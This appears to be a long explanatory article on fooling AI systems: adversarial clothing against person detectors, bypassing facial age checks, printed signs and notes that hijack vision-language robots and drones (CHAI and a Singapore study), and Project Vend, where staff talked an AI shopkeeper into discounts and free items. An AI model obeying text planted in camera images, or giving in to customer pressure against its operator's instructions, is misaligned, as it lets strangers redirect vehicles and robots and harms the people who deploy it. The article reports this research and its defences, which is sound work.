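Most of the other defences try to find and remove the pattern. Some mask or smooth finely detailed areas, while others use a second model trained to recognise patches. The table shows how often three of the four sets of clothes hid the wearer in the physical tests.

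| Defence | What it does | Clothes designed against the undefended detector | Clothes designed against the adversarially trained detector | Clothes designed against three versions at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Filters areas that are unusually rich in detail | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
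| UDF | Adds a frame trained to counteract patches | 72.7% | 71.1% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Smooths sharp changes between pixels | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | Finds complex areas and paints over them | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| APE | Limits unusual signals in suspicious areas | 92.2% | 65.6% | 94.5% |
| SAC | Finds patches with a trained model and removes them | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained model | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
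| FNC | Limits strong signals throughout the detector | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |

The last set of clothes defeated adversarial training, IDBD and LGS each in most frames, although an operator who tested only the first set would conclude that all three offered good protection. An attacker who learns of a defence can include it in the computation and search for a pattern that the defence misses, so a fair test has to let the attacker do this.

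Keeping the choice of defence secret would not have helped much here. The last set of clothes was designed with only adversarial training and FNC in mind, yet it also beat the seven other defences. These defences share enough weaknesses that an attacker who prepares for two of them may get past a third without knowing it exists. They all protected the same detector, though, so an attacker who also had to guess the detector would probably do worse.

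SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence for every set of clothes, probably because they never detected the printed pattern as a patch. In the digital tests, SAC also reduced the score for people wearing harmless random patterns from 88.5% to 48.5%, so a camera with this defence might fail to detect a customer in a boldly patterned shirt.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed, which avoids the cycle of new attacks and repairs. None of the nine defences had such a proof. *DetectorGuard* (2021) presented the first certified defence against patches that hide objects. It measures protection by certified recall, the share of real objects in a set of test images for which the proof holds.

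*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) improved on it by drawing horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, the defence blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one side contains none of it. The detector has a fair chance of finding the person on that side, and nothing printed on the patch can affect the result. The defence then combines these detections with those from the full image, in a way that stops an attacker from getting the correct ones discarded. This requires dozens of extra detector runs for every image.

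To certify one object in one image, the researchers check every position the patch could take. If for each position there is a patch-free view in which the detector finds the object well enough, the defended detector will find the object whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. In the main tests, the reported box only had to overlap the object to count as finding it.

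The main results apply to a single square patch that covers 1% of the image. When the patch was well away from the object, the best version certified 70.8% of objects in one standard collection of photographs. When the patch could lie on the object, as it does when somebody wears it, the share fell to between 11.7% and 26.9%, depending on the detector, the photographs and whether the proof also covered the object's label. DetectorGuard had certified between 2.4% and 12.0%. The protection lowers accuracy on ordinary images by only about one percentage point.

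An object without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof has to hold for the worst possible patch, which a real attacker may not find. But the certificates are almost no use for judging clothing, which can cover a much larger area. A person whose outline is half as tall as the image and a fifth as wide takes up 10% of it. If the clothes fill half of that outline, they cover 5% of the image, five times the certified area. A larger patch can only be harder to certify against, because an attacker could use it to display any smaller one.

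The method would also struggle with a pattern that covers someone from neck to ankle, because any half of the image that excludes the pattern contains little more than the person's head. Xiang and colleagues accept a similar limit. They assume that the patch leaves part of the object visible, since not even a human can detect something completely covered. This sort of defence could not guarantee detection of the Marines under the box.

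### Tyres on bombers

Armies are interested in hiding things from machines. The US Air Force's research office funded the work by Bagley and colleagues, and several researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science helped develop the tile pattern. But the best-documented decoys in use are as crude as the cardboard box.

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on top of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone, a defence news site, counted tyres on at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 aircraft. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect against drones. Because Ukraine had just announced its own land-attack missile, the site thought they were more likely meant to confuse missiles that identify targets by comparing them with stored images. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the base's tarmac, probably to draw missiles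 away from the real ones.

A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion of AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as confirmation of its theory. Her remark supports the idea that the tyres can work on some models, but she gave no measurements and mentioned no missile that had missed because of them. Business Insider had reported in 2023 that it was unclear whether the tyres would work, and no published figures have settled this since.

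Moore's main concern was response time. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new images themselves and have a model retrained quickly. If that takes six months, she argued, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

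## Face scans for age and identity, fooled by their own users

A teenager trying to pass an online age check needs the camera to find a face older than their own, whereas someone who wears patterned clothes to fool a person detector wants the camera to miss them entirely.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites and apps that carry pornography or certain other harmful material to check whether a user is an adult. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began enforcing these duties on 25 July 2025. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Many services let users choose between photographing an identity document and facial age estimation, in which a model estimates their age from a photo or short video of their face. Most of these services use outside vendors for the checks.

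### A video-game character passes as an adult

The first report of a trick came on the day the rules took effect, when X user Dany Sterkhov posted that he had passed the age check on the chat service Discord with the face of Sam Porter Bridges, the hero of the video game *Death Stranding*. The game's photo mode lets players pose the character, and Discord's software accepted the character on a monitor as a real adult. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* describes how a staff member got the same result in about thirty seconds.

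Warren's Verge report *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated* found that the trick worked on Discord, which used a vendor called k-ID, and on the discussion site Reddit, which used Persona. The social network Bluesky, which used Yoti, rejected the character, but one failed attempt doesn't show that Yoti's check was stronger in general. The evidence against k-ID's check comes from two outlets, as Gizmodo's *‘Death Stranding’ Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws* noted, and the evidence against Persona's comes from one.

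These testers were adults, but a 12-year-old could have shown the camera the same character. Warren also pointed out that the trick lets adults avoid giving their face to another company. Some of its users may be adults protecting their privacy, and a vendor can't easily tell them from children.

Patrick Hall, Persona's head of fraud, told The Verge on 31 July that the company had blocked "well over 99% of these attempts". He didn't say how many attempts there were or over what period. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, a person would need about 69 tries for a 50% chance of passing, but Warren passed within seconds. The figure may include attempts made after Persona tightened its check, or cruder attempts with still pictures.

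Hall said Persona was continually strengthening its systems but did not name a specific fix. In early 2026, k-ID said it was monitoring attempts to bypass its checks, according to TechSpot, which also mentioned reports that Discord had added a blink test. Neither vendor appears to have published a new test with the same character, so it is unclear whether the original trick still works.

### The user as attacker

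In an age check, the attacker is the user, who wants access to the restricted content or service and can keep trying at home. A failed attempt usually takes a minute or so. People who stop a robotaxi, by contrast, interfere with a service meant for somebody else, and the cone protesters had to do it in public.

Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts in December 2025. Over the following weeks, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues held five focus groups with 15 young people aged 12 to 16 for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026). The participants widely saw the ban as unfair. They experimented to learn how the age checks worked and shared what they found, so one child's discovery could help many others. The researchers recruited them through school newsletters, and the group was too small to show how common this behaviour is.

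### Passing without a trick

Some under-age users pass simply because the model misjudges their age. To see how often this might happen, suppose that a model's estimates follow a normal distribution centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of 3 years. In other words, the estimates are wrong by 3 years on average, in either direction. The standard deviation is then

σ = 3 × √(π/2) ≈ 3.76 years.

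A 16-year-old passes a threshold of 18 if the estimate is at least 2 years too high. That is 2/3.76 = 0.53 standard deviations, which happens about 30% of the time. With a threshold of 25, the estimate has to be at least 9 years too high, or 2.39 standard deviations, which happens about 0.8% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to other ages.

| True age | Chance of passing a threshold of 18 | Chance of passing a threshold of 25 |
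|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 18 | 50% | 3% |
| 21 | 79% | 14% |
| 25 | 97% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 91% |

The higher threshold stops nearly all 16-year-olds, but it also turns away 97% of people who have just turned 18 and 86% of 21-year-olds. These adults then have to prove their age another way, usually with an identity document. *Age Assurance Briefing Slides February 2026* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, notes that such a check can reveal a person's name and address, and that many adults have no document in places where the law doesn't require one. Users can also borrow or fake a document. According to EFF, a digital rights group, adults whom Discord mistakes for minors may have to choose between proving their age and accepting a restricted "teen" version of the service.

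The British government plans to ban under-16s from social media, which would create the same problem at a lower age. In Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds*, Julie Dawson of Yoti suggested a threshold of 17 or 17.5 for such a check and said almost all adults would pass easily. With the error assumed above, a threshold of 17.5 would let through 25% of 15-year-olds and reject 65% of people who had just turned 16.

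A more accurate model would turn away more people who have just turned 16, because their true age is below the threshold. With a mean absolute error of 1 year, the check would pass only 2% of 15-year-olds but turn away 88% of those who had just turned 16. Many of them would need photo ID, and about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven age-estimation models, none of them a vendor's complete age check, on three collections of photographs. The models' average errors ranged from 3.2 to 9.0 years. With a threshold of 13, about 12% of under-age faces passed in unaltered photographs.

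### Did the moustache help?

The difference between error and gaming matters for the best-known story about children and face scans. According to Euronews (2026), a mother told researchers that she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check had then verified him as 15. The trick is plausible because people with facial hair are usually adults in the photographs that models learn from.

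Sarridis and colleagues tested this idea by digitally adding a moustache to photographs. The share of under-age faces that passed stayed at about 12%. The moustache changed the decision for only 2.5% of the faces that the models had judged correctly. By the calculation above, a 12-year-old with a clean face would also have about a 21% chance of being estimated to be 15 or older. The boy may have passed because of an ordinary error rather than the pencil. Scanning him several times with and without the moustache would have helped settle the question.

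Other cosmetic changes were more effective. The strongest of the four that the team tried raised the share of under-age faces that passed from 12% to 29%. Its effect varied greatly by model. It reversed at most 7% of the most accurate model's correct decisions on any of the three collections, but up to 61% of another model's. Girls' results changed more often than boys' under every alteration. The team added the changes digitally to still photographs, so real make-up could be more or less effective in a live scan.

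Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by mistake. With three independent estimates, a 16-year-old would pass a threshold of 18 about 65% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the same face in the same room tends to get a similar estimate each time.

### How software looks for a live face

Showing the camera a game character is a presentation attack. Vendors try to stop such attacks with liveness checks, which judge whether a live person is in front of the camera. In a passive check, the user does nothing special while the software examines the video for skin texture, blinking and tiny movements, and for signs of a screen, such as the interference patterns that can appear when a camera films a display. In a prompted check, the software asks the user to perform an action, such as turning their head, and checks whether they do it.

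Both of the checks that failed in July 2025 prompted the user to move. Discord users had to open and close their mouths, and Reddit users had to move their faces. PC Gamer thought this ruled out using a picture of a character on a magazine cover. But a player can make a game character move, so passing the check showed only that somebody could control the face, not that it belonged to a living person.

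k-ID has defended its check against still pictures. After a BBC report about a young person who claimed to have fooled an age check, the company called the story "extremely improbable" because its software can spot still images, according to Biometric Update. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right.

Testers judge a liveness check by two error rates:

attacks accepted = attacks that pass ÷ all attacks tried

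genuine users rejected = live people refused ÷ all live people checked.

A check typically gives each video a score, and the vendor sets the score needed to pass. A stricter setting lets fewer attacks through but refuses more real people. Even a low refusal rate affects many users. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025. If all of these had been face scans of live people, a 1% refusal rate would have meant more than 690,000 refusals.

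The rate of accepted attacks also depends on which attacks the testers try. Suppose a check rejects all 100 printed photographs in a test but accepts 40 of 100 videos. Its overall rate is 20%, but an attacker who knows that videos work better will use one and succeed 40% of the time. Under ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for these tests, testers therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of attack.

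### Ten providers under attack

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how well age estimation software judged genuine faces. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) instead tested attacks on the deployed face scans of ten providers that supply adult websites in Europe. They counted a provider as beaten if an attack succeeded within three attempts.

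All ten providers accepted a false face in at least one of the tests. Showing the false face to the camera on a screen fooled five of them. The researchers also tried two ways of replacing the camera's picture inside the device. One fooled nine providers and the other fooled seven. Replacing the picture requires control of the device's software, so it isn't a physical attack, but in an age check the attacker usually owns the device. This method also leaves no screen in front of the camera for the provider's software to detect.

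Still images and game characters each passed four providers' checks, while recorded videos and real-time deepfakes, which swap one person's face for another's, each passed eight. Two providers flashed random colours on the screen and checked for their reflection on the face. This stopped recordings, which can't reflect colours chosen after they were made, but both providers still accepted other false faces.

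These counts are not attack success rates. If attempts were independent, a provider that stopped 79% of them would still let through an attacker with three tries about half the time (1 − 0.79³). But for a teenager who can try again, success within three attempts may be the more useful measure.

The study also can't show whether the vendors in the *Death Stranding* reports improved. k-ID and Persona were not among the providers it identified. Yoti was, but Lavermicocca and colleagues anonymized the results. Still, they published it almost a year after newspapers and websites described the game-character trick, and the same kind of trick worked on four of the ten providers.

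### From eyeglass frames to deepfakes

An age check accepts any face that looks old enough, but an identity check requires a particular face, such as the one in a passport photograph. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. The pattern on the frames, an adversarial example, could make the software fail to recognise the wearer (dodging) or mistake the wearer for somebody else (impersonation).

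Sarridis and colleagues count this among the first practical physical attacks on face recognition. Later researchers put a computed pattern on a hat, used generative models to design patches for the face, and altered faces with projected light.

Children who want to pass an age check don't need such methods, because they can use an adult's face. An impostor in an identity check has to look like a particular person, but a deepfake can now provide that person's face without a computed pattern. Lavermicocca and colleagues note that criminals have already used deepfakes for fraud elsewhere. A child can also pass an identity check if the document's owner helps, and some parents are willing to do so.

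### How often children get past the checks

Surveys in 2026 gave very different figures for how many children get round age checks. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Sims reports in *Kids are using fake mustaches, VPNs, and their parents' accounts* that about 32% of the children admitted to getting round a check, and that roughly a sixth of the parents had helped. Of the children, 46% called the checks easy to bypass and 17% called them difficult. In Ofcom's survey, only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age gate, while 16% believed they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*.

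Part of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted. The most common method in the Internet Matters survey was entering a false date of birth, which doesn't involve a camera. Fooling a face scan was less common. Ofcom also found that only 51% of children aged 8 to 17 had been asked to prove their age. If the 5% refers to the same group, it amounts to about one in ten of those who had been asked. Both surveys rely on children to admit what they did.

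In July 2026, Ofcom reported that circumvention "appears low" but called its findings early. Its data on visits to pornography sites don't depend on children's honesty. According to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*, 8% of children in its study tried to reach such sites, and half of those children reached only sites with age checks. Among that half, 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which leaves little time to complete or fool a scan.

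Many children also have easier options than gaming a scan. Pornography sites without age checks or other protections made up 33% of the results on Google's first page and 54% on Bing's. Biometric Update cites Ofcom data showing that 30% of people aged 11 to 17 had reached supposedly off-limits content in the previous six months. Only 12% of this group had used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Nansen and colleagues cite a survey of parents by Australia's online safety regulator after the ban. According to the parents, about 70% of children who had accounts on the big platforms could still use them. But most children who still held accounts had never faced an age check, so this figure is weak evidence about face scans. If services close the easier routes, more children may try to fool the camera.

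A scan that can be fooled may still be worth using, depending on its purpose. Regulators may only want to prevent casual access, and the short visits suggest that the checks do discourage some children. Lavermicocca and colleagues object that the checks also collect sensitive data from adults, which is hard to justify if children can get past them easily. Every adult who takes a scan gives up this data, even on sites where few children would try to cheat.

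Ofcom still accepts facial age estimation. Its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published in October, covers the checks that a ban for under-16s would need. It lists face scans as one of four methods that can be highly effective, alongside photo ID matching, digital identity services and banking checks. Ofcom also recognises that no method fully prevents circumvention, according to *Determining User Age* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT. Ofcom plans to publish research on how people get round the checks about a year after the ban takes effect.

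## Printed text that redirects robots and drones

Some newer robots, drones and research cars use vision-language models, which can read a written note that someone holds up and may follow its instructions. An age check can't be instructed this way because it turns a picture of a face into a number.

Developers want these models mainly for rare situations, because they can't collect training pictures of every odd road layout or emergency. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that a model with broad knowledge will apply common sense where examples are scarce. For instance, a drone that suddenly has to land can send the model a photo of the city below with a prompt to choose a safe roof. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the study's two lead professors, expects robots that interact naturally with people to rely on such models, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in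 the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

The ability to read also gives strangers a way in. The model's answer y depends on two inputs,

y = f(p, I),

where p is the operator's written prompt and I is the camera image. The operator's words arrive in p and a stranger's words arrive in I, but the model converts both into the same kind of internal representation before it composes an answer. Nothing in this design ensures that the model treats words in the image as scenery and not as orders. Li and colleagues call the general pattern a "capability–risk duality". A face-recognition lock exposes only what its camera sees, for example, while a museum guide robot also exposes its understanding of language.

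### A handwritten label

The weakness first appeared in models that only named objects. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) recounts how Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects in 2021 and found that CLIP, an image model, named each object after its label, whatever the object looked like. Goh's team called this "reading first, looking later".

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures to score how well a picture matches a description. It turns the picture and each description into lists of numbers and chooses the description whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. A word visible in the picture makes the picture's numbers more similar to the word's, and this can outweigh the object's appearance. Other models have the same weakness. When a later benchmark, SCAM, tested 99 vision-language models on photographs with handwritten labels, their accuracy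 fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

A sign in front of a robot can act as a false label, which makes the model misidentify an object, or as a prompt injection, which changes what the model does.

### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI" (AI that controls a physical machine). The idea came from a graduate student in Cardenas's security course, and the team presented the study in 2026 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

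The attacker in the study can't see inside the model but can send it images and read its answers. They also know the robot's task and its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. At the scene, they can only put up a sign or a screen, and they don't know exactly which picture the robot will take of it.

A plain sign often fails. In one test, pedestrians were crossing in front of a car controlled by DriveLM, a research driving agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two signs with differently worded instructions to go ahead had no effect, and the agent correctly decided to stop. When the researchers slightly changed the second sign's colours but kept its wording, the agent decided to drive on. Cardenas said that nobody fully understands why appearance matters so much. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) looks for an explanation by varying the text's size, sharpness and angle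 and testing whether success depends on how closely other models' internal representations of the picture and the text match.

CHAI searches for the wording first. A second language model proposes short phrases, learns which ones worked and proposes more, until there is a list of about ten. A search program then tries combinations of phrase and colour. It looks for the sign π that maximises

the sum over images i of [ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ],

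where g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants, and the bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. As with the stop-sign stickers, searching over many images produces a sign that works from more than one viewpoint. A sign tailored to a single photo of a landing site succeeded 84.4% of the time on that photo but only 48.4% on new ones, compared with 71.4% for a sign designed on many images.

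The wording mattered more than the colours, but both helped. In the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks using a phrase from an older method with tuned colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. CHAI's phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the full method, which tunes both wording and colours, succeeded 72.8% of the time.

### Drones, street photos and a small car

The researchers chose three tasks. In the first, a drone must land on either an empty roof or a crowded one, and the sign is on the crowded roof. In the second, a drone uses a program called CloudTrack to look for a particular police car, and the attacker puts a police marking on an ordinary car. Both use simulated images. In the third, DriveLM chooses its next action based on photographs of real streets. Only the driving sign gives an order. The landing sign makes a false claim about safety, and the police marking is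 a false label, much like those of 2021.

The best-known results are success rates of up to 95.5% in tracking, 81.8% in driving and 68.1% in landing. The landing figure comes from the first version of the paper and is 72.8% in the revised version. The 95.5% for tracking is a little high, since the main tracking results in the revised version don't exceed 92.5%.

The team also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the right decision was to stop. The percentages in the table show how often the model gave the attacker's answer in this test and in the three main tasks, on images not used to design the signs. InternVL is an openly available model that can run on a robot's own hardware.

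| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, street photos | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the other vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

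The often-quoted rate of at least 87% on a real vehicle applies only to GPT-4o. InternVL followed the signs less often, and some of its answers that seemed to follow them were ordinary mistakes. In the street photos, it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, and adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points.

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes when it wasn't attacked but was easier to redirect. Burbano and colleagues think this is because it is better at reading text. If they are right, replacing a robot's model with a more capable one could make the robot easier to game.

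In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something in the corridor if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe.

The rates for the small car appear to count the model's decisions on photographs, not collisions. A separate test simulated a whole drone flight. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof, but with one it landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs.

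Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also redirected the driving agent, so passers-by may not understand the message. Simulated rain had no clear effect on the landing attack against GPT-4o but lowered the tracking rate from 91% to 80%.

For comparison, the researchers tried a computed pixel pattern of the kind used on traffic signs. A pattern covering 5.5% of the picture changed the landing decision only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% changed it 40% of the time. They tested the patterns on a different model, LLaVA, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that words need much less space to change the decision.

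### What the attacker has to know

These tests all used research agents, and nobody tested a commercial robotaxi. Burbano and colleagues chose general-purpose models partly because some commercial drone controllers can run them, and did not test models trained specifically for driving. A robotaxi may use such a model or none at all, and it can also use other sensors.

Knowing the system prompt also helped. In the tracking task, the prompt described the police car the drone was looking for, so the attacker knew what words to put on the decoy. The team argues that such information often appears in product documents or leaks. Without it, an attacker would have to guess, which should be fairly easy if the drone is looking for a safe roof but much harder if it could be searching for any car in the city.

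### Paper notes on a robot's table

In a later study from Singapore, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used ordinary notes without computed wording or colours. They photographed a robot arm's workspace, where plastic fruit had to go into a blue basket, vegetables into a green one and everything else into a red one. They put one of 20 printed notes on the table and asked three models to plan the arm's next move. The arm did not move in these tests.

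The notes redirected GPT-4o 27.0% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. A friendly note with no instruction never redirected a model. Each percentage covers 1,800 trials, but these were ten repeats of 180 different combinations, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, so they provide less evidence than 1,800 independent trials would.

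Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure redirected GPT-4o and Gemini 57% to 80% of the time, depending on how the researchers had worded the robot's task. Notes that simply contradicted the task worked 20% to 47% of the time on these two models.

Clearer orders from the operator didn't protect the robot. Notes that tried to replace the sorting rule never worked when the operator had only named a basket. When the operator spelled out the whole rule, the notes succeeded 38% of the time on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite.

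In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. The researchers conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. But the answer format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so the model may have been justifying a decision it had already made. The explanations do show that the models read the notes correctly, so better text recognition would not fix the problem.

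Qwen's low rate may not reflect better judgement either. Its explanations usually didn't mention the note, and Samarakoon and colleagues think it pays less attention to text in a scene. A larger or brighter note might therefore work better. However, Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks, so inattention can't explain all of the failures.

### Other rooms, newer models and household robots

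Text on real objects can also mislead AI models in less controlled places. *Extended to Reality* (2026) describes tests in an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood, where researchers wrote messages on objects such as whiteboards. The messages misled GPT-4o-mini 55.8% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 52.3%. Success was lowest outdoors, at 43% to 50%, probably because of changing light and more complicated scenes.

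These are older models, but newer ones are also vulnerable. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, compared twelve models on digital images and found that larger models were generally easier to attack. Gemini 3 and the largest Qwen3-VL model were among the most susceptible. This fits the idea that models that read better are easier to redirect.

A model that resists attacks in one test may not resist them in another. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) used automatically generated messages in the robot's surroundings. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on a Qwen3-VL model and 59% on GPT-4o, the reverse of the order in the Singapore study.

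Some experiments skip the camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied teams of robots by adding the attacker's words directly to a robot's list of observations. This isolates the language model's response but doesn't show whether a robot would read the words on a wall.

Iranmanesh and Liu tested the older trick of false labels on a simulated household robot that had to fetch an object. Stickers bearing the object's name made it go for the wrong one in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in some of these it picked up and delivered the wrong object. The researchers had to modify the robot first, because its original object detector did not respond to written words. Because the robot often failed without any attack, they started with 1,199 episodes and kept only those in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker.

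After misreading a sticker, the robot stored the mistake in its map of the home and acted on it even after the sticker was out of view. Cars that remember traffic signs have the same weakness.

Another kind of robot uses a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements without writing out a plan first. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) attacks these models with a printed pattern rather than readable text. Where the attacker places the pattern determines which object the robot mishandles. Readable text may also be a threat to these models. Iranmanesh and Liu note that one of them, OpenVLA, uses an image-reading component that false labels can mislead.

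### Why a robot can't ignore all text

A robot that ignored all writing would be immune to these signs but unable to do many jobs. A car has to obey stop signs, and a robot in a warehouse, kitchen or hospital needs to read the labels on shelves, food and medicine. In their conference slides, Burbano and colleagues add that not all signs stay in one place. A car could recognise standard road signs with an ordinary detector, but that wouldn't help with a handwritten detour notice. In their paper, they cite videos of driverless cars struggling to understand people who direct traffic at roadworks, where the car has to take instructions from a stranger.

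*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls the problem "trust boundary confusion". Conventional software separates trusted commands from outside data, but helpful and deceptive signs reach a robot through the same camera. The paper counts a sign as helpful if following it leads to a plan that meets the robot's safety requirements. This definition is sensible, but to apply it the robot has to predict what will happen if it obeys the sign.

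Checking who wrote a message would help in a home, where a robot could take orders only from the family. Burbano and colleagues argue that this check fails on public streets and in disaster zones, because nobody can list in advance everyone who may need to direct the robot.

### Separating scene text from commands

Samarakoon and colleagues measured three simple defences, and the table shows how often the notes still worked.

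| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first defence takes almost no effort, but it depends on the model putting the operator's instruction ahead of the note. GPT-4o sometimes followed the note instead, and it obeyed two of the notes every time even when the operator had spelled out the sorting rule. Covering the text worked every time, and none of the defences made the sorting worse. But sorting plastic fruit requires no reading, so the test couldn't show the main drawback of covering text, which is that it also hides text the robot needs to read.

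The researchers also did not redesign their notes to get past the defences. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) has the same gap, because it computed its attack images against undefended models. In its tests on digital images, defences that used a separate text reader gave the most consistent protection, and one of them lowered the attack success rate to 21%, 6% and 5% on three models. Adversarial training also looked strong against printed clothing until researchers designed a pattern to beat it.

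Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, try to remove only the text in an image likely to influence a model's answer. Their method replaces that text with unrelated words, repeats this with different words, and checks whether the model's answers agree. They report a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1% on collections of misleading images. On a road, though, the text most likely to influence a driving decision may be a genuine warning, and the method would replace that too.

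### A second opinion and fixed rules

The second-check defence gave the same model the same photograph again, along with the original command and the proposed plan. It missed about 15% of GPT-4o's redirected plans (4.1 ÷ 27.0), mostly when the note claimed some kind of authority. A sensor that doesn't process text would be a more independent check. In the corridor test, a lidar would have detected a vehicle in the way whatever the sign said, though it could not have identified which car belonged to the police.

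*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends that a language model should never control a robot's motors directly. A separate program with fixed rules could then block any command to drive the car towards an obstacle, even if the model had output that command. This would have prevented a crash in the corridor if the program had detected the obstacle without relying on the misled model.

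Such rules can only block actions that somebody has listed as dangerous. Putting a banana in the wrong basket or following the wrong car breaks no safety rule. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking". Burbano and colleagues want robots to also judge whether an instruction suits their surroundings and mission. But if the same vision-language model makes that judgement, a sign may influence it too.

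Attackers can also exploit a robot's safety rules. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how false spoken warnings of a few words can stop a robot. A filter that removed words such as "stop" would also block genuine warnings from people nearby. Other defences prevented some of the sudden stops, but the robots then waited, raised false alerts or kept acknowledging the warning instead of doing their work.

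## An AI shopkeeper talked into giving away its stock

An AI shopkeeper reads customers' messages all day as part of its job, whereas a robot is exposed to a stranger's sign only if it comes across one. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well and how safely AI models run businesses, had an AI run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius. Claudius was an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, and first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

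### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The first phase lasted about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Claudius could also search the web and keep notes. Under its system prompt, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

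Claudius sold real goods to real customers, but people did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails.

The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much less firm about money. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

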